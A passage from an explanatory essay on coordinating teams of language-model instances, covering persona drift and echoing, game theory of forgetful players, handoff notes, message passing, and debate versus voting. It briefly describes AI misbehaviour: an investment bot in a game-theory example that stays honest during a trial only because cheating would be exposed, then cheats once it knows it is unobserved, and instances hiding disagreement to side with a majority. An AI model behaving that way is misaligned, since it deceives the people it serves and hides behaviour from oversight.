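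The remedy is to have instances work on the problem before they exchange messages. In *The Interaction Tax* (2026), whose teams combined different models, one member began a mathematics problem with an unusual fractal-like idea, then switched to a standard construction after seeing another member's approach. In another run, choosing the best of several solutions improved results, but only because the members had written them without seeing each other's. The Checker should therefore write its verdict before it reads the Builder's explanation.

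### How roles fade

A role can weaken even when nobody argues against it. In *persona drift*, an instance gradually departs from its assigned role. In *role confusion*, it loses track of which side of the conversation is its own. In *echoing*, it adopts its partner's language or goals, as when a Checker starts defending the code it should be testing.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a general explanation of why a role might not hold. In this account, a model first learns to imitate many characters from its training text, and later training favours one of them, a helpful assistant. A role prompt then has to keep the model some distance from this default. A Checker that must reject work is further from the helpful assistant than a Builder that does as the Planner asks.

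Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Echoing* across more than 2,500 conversations, mainly between a customer and a seller of cars, hotel rooms or supplies. Echoing occurred in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model, and began on average after seven or eight turns. About 93% of all conversations still ended in a deal, so an operator who counted only completed deals would have missed the echoing.

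More detailed prompts did not stop the echoing. The shortest prompt said only that the instance was a customer's agent booking a room. A longer one described the customer's intentions, and the longest added that the agent was not responsible for the hotel's revenue. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64 to 73% of conversations whichever prompt it had. More reasoning effort made almost no difference.

Customers and sellers have competing goals and, in these experiments, often ran on different models. Echoing was rarer in consultations between a doctor and a patient, so a team with a common goal may have less of it. But instances of the same model may echo each other more. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) paired three models in every combination, with one instance as a client and the other as its adviser. By human judgement, GPT-4o mini echoed in 82% of conversations with a copy of itself and in 57 to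 63% of those with the other two models. DeepSeek-V3.2 also echoed most with a copy of itself, but Qwen-Plus did not.

### Keeping a role in place

Luo and Laban changed how the harness labels the history, which eliminated echoing, again as judged by humans. Model makers train models on conversations in which every line belongs to a "user" or an "assistant". These labels fit poorly when both speakers are models, since each is the other's user. Luo and Laban stored the history under the speakers' real names and relabelled it for each instance, so that its own lines appeared as "self" and the others as "partner". The relabelling also reduced persona drift, but only somewhat.

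Two other possible causes in *SPASM* are the model's tendency to return to its default assistant role and a feedback loop, in which one instance's lapse enters the other's context and makes a similar lapse more likely. Relabelling does not remove either cause.

Restating the role in each reply also helps. Shekkizhar and colleagues required each reply to include a short description of the speaker's role along with the message. With GPT and Claude models, this cut echoing to about 9%. Reminding the instances of their identities every few turns worked less well because it disrupted the conversation.

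*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared reminders more closely, using newer models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models played students with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Repeating the whole persona reduced drift by 35 to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22 to 27%. Repeating the text only after drift appeared worked no better than repeating it on a fixed schedule.

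The best method, which cut drift by 87%, used a separate monitor that wrote a few sentences about the specific mistake. However, the monitor saw the same ratings that Leins and colleagues used to measure drift, so its corrections could have steered the models towards better ratings in particular. Their study also tested characters, and jobs may be easier to maintain. A correction for the Checker would be equally specific: "You repaired line 40. Report the fault and leave the repair to the Builder."

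Compaction does not replace such corrections. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports that models drifted from their usual assistant manner in long coding sessions and that compaction did not reliably reset them. Inserting a single exchange restored that manner but also made the models more compliant in general.

A fault in the harness can also remove the role prompt entirely. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated an agent called Paul, an instance of Claude Opus 4.5, which one day began to treat Paul as somebody else. The harness had sent the role prompt only when it started the conversation. Every later request included the conversation but not the role prompt.

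Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault. Without the role prompt, 37 of 40 conversations went wrong after automated check-ins, some after a single one, compared with none of 20 when every request included the prompt. A rich exchange with a person could keep an instance in its role for a while without the prompt. Other agents behaved normally but said they were Claude when asked who was speaking, so an operator would not have noticed the loss from their ordinary work. The surest check is to look at the requests the harness actually sends, especially after it resumes a conversation.

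### Differences that come from history

Instances can also become different from one another without role prompts. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) placed ten instances of Llama 2, an early open model, on a simulated grid. The instances started with no personalities or memories and differed only in name and position. At each of 100 steps, an instance exchanged messages with any others within five squares, rewrote a summary of its situation and chose a move.

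The summaries came to differ widely between instances, while the messages within a neighbourhood grew more alike. One instance invented hashtags that its neighbours then adopted, and groups began to discuss caves and hills that did not exist. On a personality questionnaire, nine of the ten instances had the same type at the start, but by the end there were five types among the ten.

The personality types are weak evidence, since most of the instances began near the middle of several scales, where a few changed answers can change the type. Takata and colleagues also did not test whether the differences made the group better at anything. The separate summaries are stronger evidence, because they show that private history gives each instance different material to work from, which a persona does poorly. The bug hunters on Anthropic's forum also specialised, even though their prompts were identical.

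These differences end with the session, except for what the notes preserve. If all three instances start the next session from the same note, they again differ only in their role prompts and tools.

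## What forgetful instances can achieve without talking, and what a note is worth

Instances that start a session without a note and cannot send messages can still follow a plan that the operator wrote into their role prompts. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on one another, gives a way to work out how well the best such plan can do. The value of a note is how much better the instances do with it than with that plan alone.

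### A team as one forgetful player

Game theorists draw a decision problem as a tree, with a branch for each choice. An *information set* is a group of points in the tree that a player cannot tell apart, so the player must follow the same rule at all of them. A player with *perfect recall* remembers every information set it has passed through and what it did there. A player with *imperfect recall* has forgotten some of this. Harold Kuhn introduced the distinction in 1953, and game theorists rarely studied forgetful players after that.

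The forgetful player can be interpreted as a team. John Isbell proposed this in 1957, according to Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). His player was an organisation of many agents who have the same interests but act at different times. If one agent knows something and the next does not, the organisation has forgotten it. According to *Team Belief DAG* (2022), the equivalence holds in both directions. A team's problem becomes that of one forgetful player if we ignore which member makes which decision, and it becomes a team's problem again if we divide the decisions among members who each remember their own.

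The Planner and the Builder are then one player who knew the date rule when writing the message and had forgotten it when writing the code. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, suggest treating copies of one program running in different places the same way. The equivalence doesn't depend on shared weights, so it would also hold for three people with a common goal.

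Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, measure how much a player loses by forgetting by dividing its best payoff with perfect recall by its best payoff without it. They prove that a player with no opponents loses nothing, except when something it could not know while planning depends on chance, or when it is *absentminded*, meaning it cannot tell whether it has already faced the same decision. The operator can put everything already known into the role prompts, so a note is useful for recording what the team discovers as it works and how far it has got.

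Their example of the first case is Dory, who sees which of n options chance has picked and must match it twice. By the second time she has forgotten it, so her chance of success is 1/n at best. A Builder who has to choose between two equally likely date orders is in the same position and has a 50% chance. If a note delivers the rule with probability q, the chance rises to q + (1 − q)/2, which is 90% when q is 80%.

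In the second example, Lenny must choose left for the first half of n rounds and right for the rest, but his memory resets after every round. His best strategy is to toss a fair coin each round, which succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ, or on average once in 1,024 attempts for ten rounds. If he could keep a tally of the rounds, he would always succeed.

A useful note can be much shorter than the information behind it. Piccione and Rubinstein's (1997) reply to their critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, describes an officer who can't explain the enemy's position to the artillery but can still tell it whether to fire. Similarly, the Builder needs the words "day first" but doesn't need the accounts office's reasons.

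### Two ways to randomise

A player can randomise by drawing a complete plan at the start, such as "left both times" or "right both times", or by making a new draw at each decision. Kuhn proved that the two methods are equivalent for a player with perfect recall, who remembers the first move and can adjust the odds of the second draw to match. A player who has forgotten the first move must use the same odds after left as after right, so separate draws cannot reproduce a random choice between those two plans. The equivalence fails under imperfect recall, as Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) note.

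*Correlated strategies and team coordination* (Farina, 2021) describes a game in which a team does better by randomizing together than separately. Two team members and an opponent each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails, and the team wins 1 if all three match. If the members choose at random separately, both match the opponent a quarter of the time. If they agree beforehand on two plans, "both heads" and "both tails", and draw one at random, both match the opponent half the time. They can make the draw without talking, because a common clock can give both the same random number. A harness could do the same for a team of instances by putting one random number in every prompt.

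von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, studied teams whose members must draw separately against an opponent. In Iimura (2024)'s summary, they proved that a best set of separate strategies always exists and belongs to an equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. No other equilibrium gives the team more. Members who can talk privately throughout the game do better still, and Farina adds that their best plan is also easier to compute, because they act as a single player who forgets nothing.

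### The absent-minded driver

Sometimes separate draws are better than any complete plan. In Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example, a driver in a bar plans the trip home. The highway has two exits that look alike, and the driver will not remember having passed one. Taking the first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. Taking the second leads home, worth 4. Missing both leads to a motel, worth 1.

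A job that takes two sessions can have the same structure. An instance with an empty context and no note can't tell whether it is in the first session, when it should keep working, or the second, when it should deliver the result. A result delivered in the first session is worth nothing, and if the instance never delivers, someone else has to use whatever they can from the files.

The driver cannot get home by following a fixed rule, because exiting whenever possible gives 0 and never exiting gives 1. Drawing one of these two plans in the bar doesn't help, since the average lies between 0 and 1. But suppose the driver makes a new draw at each exit and continues with probability p. The driver gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p², so the expected payoff is

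4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

A fair coin gives a payoff of 1.25. The payoff reaches its maximum of 4/3 at p = 2/3, where the slope, 4 − 6p, is zero. A player with perfect recall would get 4, three times as much. Isbell had already shown that, without an opponent, random choices like these can beat every fixed plan only if the player is absentminded.

### Pricing the note

Piccione and Rubinstein did not allow their driver any memory aid. Adding one gives a price for a note. Let the driver put a sticker on the dashboard after passing the first exit, and let q be the probability of seeing it at the second. A driver who sees the sticker exits and gets 4. A driver who sees none continues with probability p, as before. The payoff is

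p[4q + (1 − q)(4 − 3p)] = 4p − 3(1 − q)p²

For q below 1/3, the best p is 2/(3(1 − q)) and the payoff is 4/(3(1 − q)). For q of 1/3 or more, the best p is 1 and the payoff is 1 + 3q.

| Probability of seeing the sticker (q) | Best probability of continuing without it | Payoff | Gain over no sticker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 1.48 | 0.15 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.50 | 1.17 |
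| 0.9 | 1 | 3.70 | 2.37 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.00 | 2.67 |

The last column gives the most payoff the driver should give up to have the sticker. Even a sticker that the driver misses half the time nearly doubles the payoff. Once q reaches 1/3, the driver can stop randomising and simply continue unless they see the sticker.

Improving the note's reliability helps more when the note is already fairly reliable. Raising q from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.15, whereas raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.30. An unreliable note adds little partly because the driver still has to hedge against not seeing it.

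An old sticker from an earlier trip would make the driver leave at the first exit and get nothing. A probability f of this happening multiplies the payoff by 1 − f. With q = 0.9, a 10% chance of an old sticker lowers the payoff from 3.70 to 3.33, a loss of 0.37. Lowering q from 0.9 to 0.8 would lose only 0.30. So if readers usually find a note, removing stale copies can matter more than making the note slightly easier to find.

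### Ten instances and ten tasks

In the second problem, ten identical instances must each choose one of ten tasks, in no particular order and without communicating. The team's score is the number of different tasks it covers. Viewed as a single player, the team faces the same decision ten times without knowing which turn it is on.

If all ten instances follow the same fixed rule, such as "take the first task", they cover one task. If each chooses at random, the probability that no instance picks a given task is (9/10)¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the team covers 10 × (1 − 0.35), or about 6.5 tasks, on average. It covers all ten about once in 2,756 attempts. Covering 9.5 on average would take 29 instances. If the harness numbers the instances from 1 to 10 and each takes the task with its own number, ten instances cover all ten tasks.

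Real instances may do worse than random choice. In Anthropic's game project, 18 of 30 instances gave their branch the same name. If the ten instances all favoured the same task, choosing it 60% of the time and otherwise picking evenly among the other nine, they would cover only about 4.3 tasks on average.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, analyse a small version with two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and the other to work. If both taxis must follow the same rule, their best option is for each to choose a group by coin toss, which serves 1.5 groups on average. Giving each taxi a different instruction would let them serve both groups.

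Suppose identical team members all follow the same rule, and no small change to that shared rule improves the result. Then, provably, no member can improve the result by changing its own behaviour alone. An operator who adjusts one instance at a time may therefore wrongly conclude that the team can't do better. For example, if nine instances choose among ten tasks at random and the tenth always takes task 3, the team covers about 6.5 tasks on average, the same as when all ten choose at random. Coverage improves only when the operator gives several instances different instructions at the same time.

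Random choice isn't always the best common rule. If each group of passengers is so large that it needs both taxis, the taxis should always go to the same place. In another example, ten robots earn 1 if they all choose action a, and slightly more if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c. If they randomised between b and c, they would get the second combination at most 39% of the time, so identical robots should all choose a.

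### What the driver should think on the road

Piccione and Rubinstein begin with a driver who cannot randomise and has therefore decided to continue, for a payoff of 1. On reaching an exit, this driver thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting seems to be worth 2. The driver knew in the bar that an exit would come and has learned nothing since, yet now wants to change the plan. But a driver who always exits must be at the first exit, where exiting is worth 0, and so should continue.

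Randomising does not remove the problem. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips in three, so at an exit it seems reasonable to assign probability 3/5 to its being the first. If the driver may now choose a new probability for this exit and any later one, the best choice is to continue with probability 1/3. The only rule the driver would not want to change at an exit is to continue with probability 4/9, but its expected payoff, calculated at the bar before the trip, is only about 1.19.

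Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. They argue that a driver at one exit can decide only what to do there and must treat behaviour at the other as fixed. Under the original plan, exiting is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1, where the 2 is what a driver who passes the first exit can expect from the rest of the trip. This also comes to 1.6, so the driver has no reason to abandon the plan.

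Piccione and Rubinstein were not persuaded, and asked why a driver should treat a change of mind as a single event when the same circumstances may recur and presumably lead to the same thoughts. Barton Lipman described an approach in which the new rule applies at both exits, which again leads to exiting with probability 5/9. Piccione and Rubinstein's objection has some force for copies of one model, since an argument that persuades one instance to drop its instructions may well persuade the others.

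Later work has narrowed the dispute. Tewolde and colleagues (2023) consider two ways of reasoning midway, each with its own rule for forming beliefs. In one, the player considers changing a single action. In the other, the player considers changing the policy throughout the information set. The plan that is best from the start passes both tests. Piccione and Rubinstein themselves called commitment to that plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior". An operator writes role prompts before any instance runs, and so can choose the best plan without settling how an instance should reason midway.

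Itzhak Gilboa's model is closer to a team with role prompts. It treats the driver as two agents, either of whom may reach the highway first. If one always exits and the other always continues, the payoff is 4 when the agent that continues comes first and 0 otherwise, an average of 2. Piccione and Rubinstein objected that a single driver cannot achieve this. Two instances with different prompts can, and the difference between their prompts is worth exactly as much as a sticker with q = 1/3. If the harness also gives each instance its session number, the payoff rises to 4.

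### Finding the best plan

The driver's problem takes one line of calculus because there is only one probability to choose. In general the payoff is a polynomial in the probabilities of all the actions, and Tewolde and colleagues show that maximising it is NP-hard. This means that no known method always solves the problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size. The problem is NP-hard even with a single information set and a tree three moves deep, and also for some players who are forgetful but not absentminded. It is easy for a single player with perfect recall. It also remains easy for some kinds of forgetting, and *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) adds to the list.

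Choosing what to remember is also hard. Berker and colleagues consider a player who can restore only a limited amount of memory and wants the part that raises the payoff most. Finding that part is NP-hard, even if the player can look up the value of the best plan for every option. Writing a 2,000-token handoff note involves a similar choice, so an operator shouldn't expect a general method for finding the best contents.

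These results concern the worst cases, and approximate methods often do well. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight algorithms on 61 problems, some with millions of points in the tree. A commercial program that guarantees the best answer finished on only 28% of them. Methods that improve a plan in small steps handled much larger problems. The most successful were regret matching methods, which give more weight to actions that would have done better in earlier rounds. In the reported examples where the best answer was known, the small-step methods found it. But Tewolde and colleagues built a problem in which all of these methods settle on a plan arbitrarily worse than the best one.

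### Where the analogy stops

The player in these models knows the whole game tree, the payoffs and its own plan, and forgets only what has happened. An instance has its plan only if the prompt contains it, and may not follow it. It is also a poor source of random numbers if it favours the same choices as its copies. An operator who wants an instance to continue with probability 2/3 should have the harness make the random draw.

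Real instances also have more clues than the driver. Two sessions almost never begin with identical contexts, and an instance that finds a half-finished Python file can infer that someone has already worked there. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that information sets represent some kinds of partial forgetting poorly, such as when a person would recognise the first exit with certainty but be unsure at the second. Likewise, an instance may recognise a first session by its empty folder but be unsure in any later one.

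Unlike the sticker, which has a single meaning that the driver always understands, a handoff note contains many statements. A later instance can misread some of them or trust one that was wrong from the start, so q at best summarizes several different failures.

In theory, extra memory is harmless only for a player who acts alone and chooses the best plan. Berker and colleagues give an example with a customer and an investment bot that can cheat during a free trial or after receiving the money. If the bot cannot tell the two stages apart, it behaves honestly in both, because cheating would probably expose it during the trial. If it can remember that the trial is over, it will take the money. The customer foresees this and walks away, which leaves both worse off. A team that deals with outsiders may therefore lose by keeping a note, even an accurate one that every instance reads.

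## Passing messages between instances

An instance receives a handoff note only at the start of its session. During the session, instances share what they know through messages. In the example, the Planner's first message left out the one rule the Builder needed. An operator can reduce such losses by deciding who may write to whom, when a message enters the reader's context, what form it takes and what the reader keeps.

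### Who may write to whom

In the simplest arrangement, every message goes through a lead. Claude Code's ordinary helpers mostly work this way, returning their results to the instance that started them. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature in which team members write to each other directly. The lead names each member, and the harness keeps a mailbox file for each one. A new member receives the lead's opening prompt and the project's standing instructions, but nothing from the lead's conversation. A lead that omits the date rule therefore causes the same trouble as the Planner did.

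The team can also use a forum, where an instance posts a message once and the others read it when they choose. Anthropic's 45 bug hunters used a forum this way.

Writing a message once takes little compute, but every instance that reads it uses more. If each of n instances writes one message per round and all the others read it, the team does n(n − 1) readings per round. If one instance is the lead, and each of the others sends it a report and gets one reply, the team does 2(n − 1).

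| Instances | Readings per round, everyone reads everyone | Readings per round, through a lead | Readings by the lead alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 90 | 18 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,998 | 999 |

If 1,000 instances each send a 200-token message to all the others every round, each instance has to read 199,800 tokens per round, which would fill a million-token context after five rounds. With a lead that collects the messages and passes information on, the other 999 instances avoid this reading, but the lead still has to read just as much and may leave out something important. A forum reduces reading only if its members skip some of the posts.

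Six readings are not a problem for three instances. Claude Code still makes broadcasting slightly inconvenient, because a member has to message each of the others separately to reach everyone.

### When a message enters the context

A model cannot take in a message partway through a reply. According to Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions*, a busy instance reads new messages between tool calls, and a message to an idle instance starts a new turn. If the Planner remembers the date rule while the Builder is writing script 4, the Builder will see the correction only after producing all 2,800 tokens of the file. In the bookings that Paliskara and colleagues studied, instances often completed an order before the crucial request reached their context.

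The sender may not know that a message went unread. Earlier versions of Claude Code reported messages in a rapid burst as sent even when the receiving session dropped them. The program now refuses to send them and tells the model to combine the rest into one message or wait. It also drops identical repeats and queues at most 50 messages for a session, so two instances that keep answering each other eventually stop.

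This is *push* delivery, in which the sender decides when a message enters the reader's context. Under *pull* delivery, messages wait outside the context until the reader's own rules select them. Sreedhar, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies*, describe an inbox by four choices: a reading rule R, a memory rule M, a deposit d and a set of permitted replies V. If Q is the queue of waiting messages and K is what the instance has in its context, then at each step

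A = R(Q), with at most b messages in A

K′ = M(K ∪ A), with at most C tokens in K′

The reading rule determines the messages A, and the memory rule determines what stays in the new context K′. The deposit is a sum that a sender can attach to have its message read sooner. The sender gets it back if the recipient reads and answers the message. The permitted replies range from a bare yes or no, through a conditional yes, to full disclosure of the reasons. Push is the special case in which the instance reads messages in order of arrival, forgets the oldest first, asks for no deposit and may reply as it likes.

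Sreedhar and colleagues tested several reading rules on an instance that had 32 short messages waiting, one of which contained a request it had to answer with yes or no. Nine of the messages, including the one with the request, carried a deposit. An unread request counted as a no, so an instance that read nothing would have been right about half the time.

| Messages the instance reads | Correct after 4 | Correct after 16 | Tokens used for 16 |
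|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first | 52% | 72% | 753 |
| Those with a deposit first | 68% | 98% | 371 |
| Closest to its stated interests first | 80% | 89% | 598 |
| Those the model picks from one-line previews | 93% | 95% | 1,341 |

Reading all 32 messages used 740 tokens and gave 93% correct answers. Letting the model choose therefore used more tokens than reading everything and was no more accurate. Choosing would make more sense with long messages, or with a model that is easily confused by clutter. When Sreedhar and colleagues added 32 messages to the context of GPT-5.4 mini, its accuracy fell from 93% to 77%, but two larger models showed no comparable loss.

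Pull matters more under heavy spam. In simulated societies of 1,000 to 16,000 agents, one agent had to find ten of the 24 agents who shared its private interest. Sreedhar and colleagues sent so much unwanted mail that an agent reading in order of arrival never reached the request. When agents read messages with a deposit first, the searching agent found about 60% of the 24 at every size. The test was set up so that push would fail, so the result shows that a deposit can help under extreme load but not how often such a load occurs. The agent counts also overstate the evidence, because agents that saw the same information shared one answer, and a run with 16,000 agents used only 6 to 23 calls to the model.

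Deposits work against spam only while spammers deposit less than everyone else. When a spammer matched the other senders' deposit, requests were read in order of arrival, and when a spammer doubled it, no genuine requests were read.

The losses grew when agents had to forward a request. When only half of the 1,005 agents on a network had the deposit rule, direct search found 42% as many suitable agents as when all of them used it. Search through contacts, where requests travelled almost four steps on average, found only 5% as many. A request with a 50% chance of passing each of four inboxes would pass all four about 6% of the time, which is close to the observed 5%.

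All the agents in a run shared one model, but each worked for a different person. A team with one operator has no outside spammers, so it can do without deposits. But each forwarding still adds a chance of loss, so a rule that passes from the Planner to the Builder and then to the Checker can get lost at either step.

### What form a message takes

An instance can send its evidence or its conclusion. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give an example in which sending conclusions is useless. One agent knows which of two equally common connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. Each agent correctly puts the probability of a match at 50%, whichever connector it knows about. The agents learn nothing from exchanging these probabilities, but they need only exchange the connectors' names to find out whether they match.

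To measure the loss, let Y be the correct answer, S the information that all the agents share, U their private evidence and P the probabilities they would report if they calculated perfectly. The loss from sending P in place of U is

I(Y; U | S, P)

which is the information about the answer that the evidence still holds for someone who already has the probabilities. In the connector example it is one bit, the whole answer. In a larger test with several specifications to compare, predictions from reported probabilities were right in 44 of 60 cases. When the final reader received the specifications themselves, it was right in all 60. These teams resemble the Planner, the Builder and the Checker fairly closely, since copies of one small model held different information and worked toward a common answer.

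Agents need to share only their probabilities when each agent's evidence is independent of the others', given the answer. Suppose the Builder and the Checker start at even odds, rely on different tests, and each conclude that a script is 70% likely to be correct. Multiplying their odds of 7 to 3 gives 49 to 9, or about 84%. If both relied on the same test, the correct probability is still 70%. An instance reading their messages can tell which case applies only if the messages name their sources.

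Agents can send much less text if the one that needs information asks for it first. In another of Chu and Shen's tests, one agent had a table of 16 or 64 entries and another knew which entry mattered. With 64 tokens for messages, the team answered all 100 questions correctly when the second agent asked for the entry it needed, and 74 when the first had to send entries without knowing the question. The advantage disappeared when a program compressed the whole table to fit into the message. But with a table of 1,024 entries compressed into 256 tokens, the reader got 3 of 25 answers wrong until it had eight times as much room for reasoning. Asking first also depends on the agent including the question, which Gemma, a small model from Google, failed to do in 32 of 50 exchanges.

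The note from session one is only 400 tokens long, so the Planner could copy all of it into its first message. Once the notes reach 2,000 tokens, it would be better for the Builder to ask for just the rules on dates.

Many designers also divide messages into fixed parts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) labels each message with a type, such as "inform", "request" or "query", and identifies the message it answers. In *MASBench* (2026), a benchmark for teams whose members see only part of their surroundings, the harness writes a line giving the sender's position, load and goal. A second line gives an observation, and the model adds one sentence of its own. The harness rejects coordinates and quantities that the evidence does not support, which keeps some invented facts out of the receiving instance's context.

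Prompts may also be easier to improve when messages share a common structure. *MAS-PromptBench* (Bai and Shi, 2026) found automatic tuning of role prompts more promising in that case. However, strict formats can break. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) describes a program in which the manager sent a structured record where the receiving software expected plain text. Labelled lines of plain text avoid this problem, and a model can read them without special software.

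A message from another instance should also not count as the user's permission. Claude Code tells the recipient that the message came from another session, not from the user, so that an instance cannot approve an action on the user's behalf.

### What the reader keeps

Reading a message does not help an instance that has forgotten it by the time it is needed. Sreedhar and colleagues tested this with an agent that organised up to 20 meetings at once, each with five invitees. After two rounds of replies, they picked one meeting at random and asked the agent to propose new times for it. They counted how often it proposed a time that an invitee had already rejected.

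| What the agent kept, with 20 meetings | Proposals that repeated a rejected time |
|---|---|
| The newest messages, dropping the oldest | 97% |
| Whole conversations, dropping the least recently active | 80% |
| Conversations the model chose to keep | 58% |
| Everything | About 11% |

Dropping the oldest messages did so badly because the agent kept the latest reply about a meeting but lost the rejections before it. With only two meetings, all the rules did about equally well.

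Even the best limited memory gave poor results, because the agent had to decide what to keep before it knew which meeting would come up. Keeping everything worked, but it took 10.5 times as many tokens as giving the agent only the conversation it needed, with about the same accuracy. This is a good reason to store old messages in files, one for each meeting, and open the right one when a decision is due. Sreedhar and colleagues caution that the ranking of the rules depended partly on the instructions, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other prompts.

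An invitee instead needs to keep track of the hours it has already promised to others. Even with every earlier reply in its context, the model offered an hour it had promised elsewhere in 60 to 69% of cases. A short list gathering the promises from many conversations reduced this to 28% with 20 invitations. The Builder has a similar problem when rules about dates and amounts appear in messages about different scripts. It should copy each rule into a list when the message arrives, and can then discard most of the message.

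### When each instance knows something different

Even an instance that has read and kept a fact may not mention it. Psychologists study this problem in people with *hidden profiles*, a type of group task that Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. The facts that every member knows favour a wrong choice, and the right choice becomes clear only when members combine the facts that each alone knows. According to *Consilience* (2026), a review of such studies found that groups spend much more time on the facts they share than on the others, and choose correctly less often than groups whose members all know every fact.

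Anthropic ran a hidden profile test, in which it split the facts for a decision between two options among four instances of a model. Across 400 decisions per model, groups of Mythos 5 were right more than half the time, while groups of every other model tested were right less than half the time.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, explain when a group can recover from a wrong majority. They use three quantities. The withholding rate c is the probability that an instance which disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway. The adoption rate a is the probability that it then comes to hold that answer itself. The correction rate γ measures how much more often open disagreement turns wrong answers into right ones than the reverse. If nearly everyone starts out wrong, each round multiplies the share of instances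 with the right answer by

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

The correct minority grows if this number is above 1, which means that c must be below

c* = γ / (γ + a)

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, c* is about 0.55. In the first rounds, the correct minority grows by 27% if instances hide their disagreement 30% of the time, but shrinks by 17% if they hide it 70% of the time.

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine models by comparing what each instance told the group with what it answered in private. They do not treat the private answer, which is only a second output, as proof of what a model believes. The further a team's withholding rate was above its own threshold, the less the team gained from discussion, both on the researchers' own hidden profiles and on two of three other tests. Asking the instances to answer honestly reduced withholding, and asking them to value cohesion increased it.

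Teams gained more from discussion when the models' reasoning was switched off. Reasoning models voiced disagreement more often, but they also adopted the majority's answer more readily and mostly shared evidence for their own choice. An operator should therefore ask for evidence against an answer as well as for it.

The threshold applies only when each instance sees at least three others. In a team of three, each instance sees only two, so the formula is at best a rough guide for the 12 scripts. The advice to report disagreement openly doesn't depend on the formula.

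### When a message is wrong

An instance that gives more weight to a lone message is also more likely to believe a false one. In another of Anthropic's tests, an instance made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scouts. The scouts were simple scripts, and one of them lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered. Nobody warned the instance that a scout might be unreliable, but because the reports overlapped, the lies eventually contradicted the honest scouts' reports.

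Mythos 5 chose the right route about 85% of the time even as the scout lied more often, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Newer models generally did better. Instances on a team with a common goal don't lie to each other, but a mistaken message from the Checker can do the same damage as a lie.

Anthropic points out that a general instruction to be more sceptical, or more trusting, would improve results on one test and worsen them on the other. The Builder needs a way to check a particular message. If the Planner says where a rule comes from, the Builder can open the note and read the line.

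### Debate and voting

Designers often hope that discussion will also correct errors when all the instances have the same information. In 2023, Du and colleagues had several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Debate did better than a single answer on arithmetic, factual questions and short biographies. But a debate among three instances over three rounds produces nine answers, and an operator could instead collect nine separate answers and take the most common one.

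A simple model shows why debate might add nothing to such a vote. In this model, an instance's opinion is an urn with three balls for the right answer and two for the wrong one, so it answers correctly with probability 0.6. It then receives an answer from an identical copy and adds a ball for that answer. The share of right balls becomes 4/6 with probability 0.6 and 3/6 with probability 0.4, which still averages 0.6. A particular debate may raise or lower the share, but the expected change is zero. Choi and colleagues proved in 2025 that debate among identical copies has this property if they update their opinions by counting answers. A vote is more accurate than a single answer because errors can cancel out. Five independent voters who are each right 60% of the time have a correct majority 68% of the time, although copies of one model gain less because they make many of the same errors.

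*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared the two methods, with the same number of answers for each, on 23 small open models. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Test | One answer | Vote over nine answers | Debate, three instances and three rounds | Debate with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 90.6 | 91.5 | 90.0 |
| School mathematics | 87.9 | 91.0 | 91.2 | 88.5 |
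| Academic knowledge | 69.9 | 76.8 | 76.5 | 75.2 |
| Common sense | 72.6 | 80.6 | 78.3 | 73.9 |

Debate never clearly beat the vote, and it used 3.4 times as many tokens, mostly because the instances reread each other's answers every round. Nearly all of its benefit came from the first exchange. In a separate test with mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after one exchange and then stayed flat. The personas were extreme, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, so their poor results are weak evidence about prompts that assign jobs. Teams with three very similar personas did worst.

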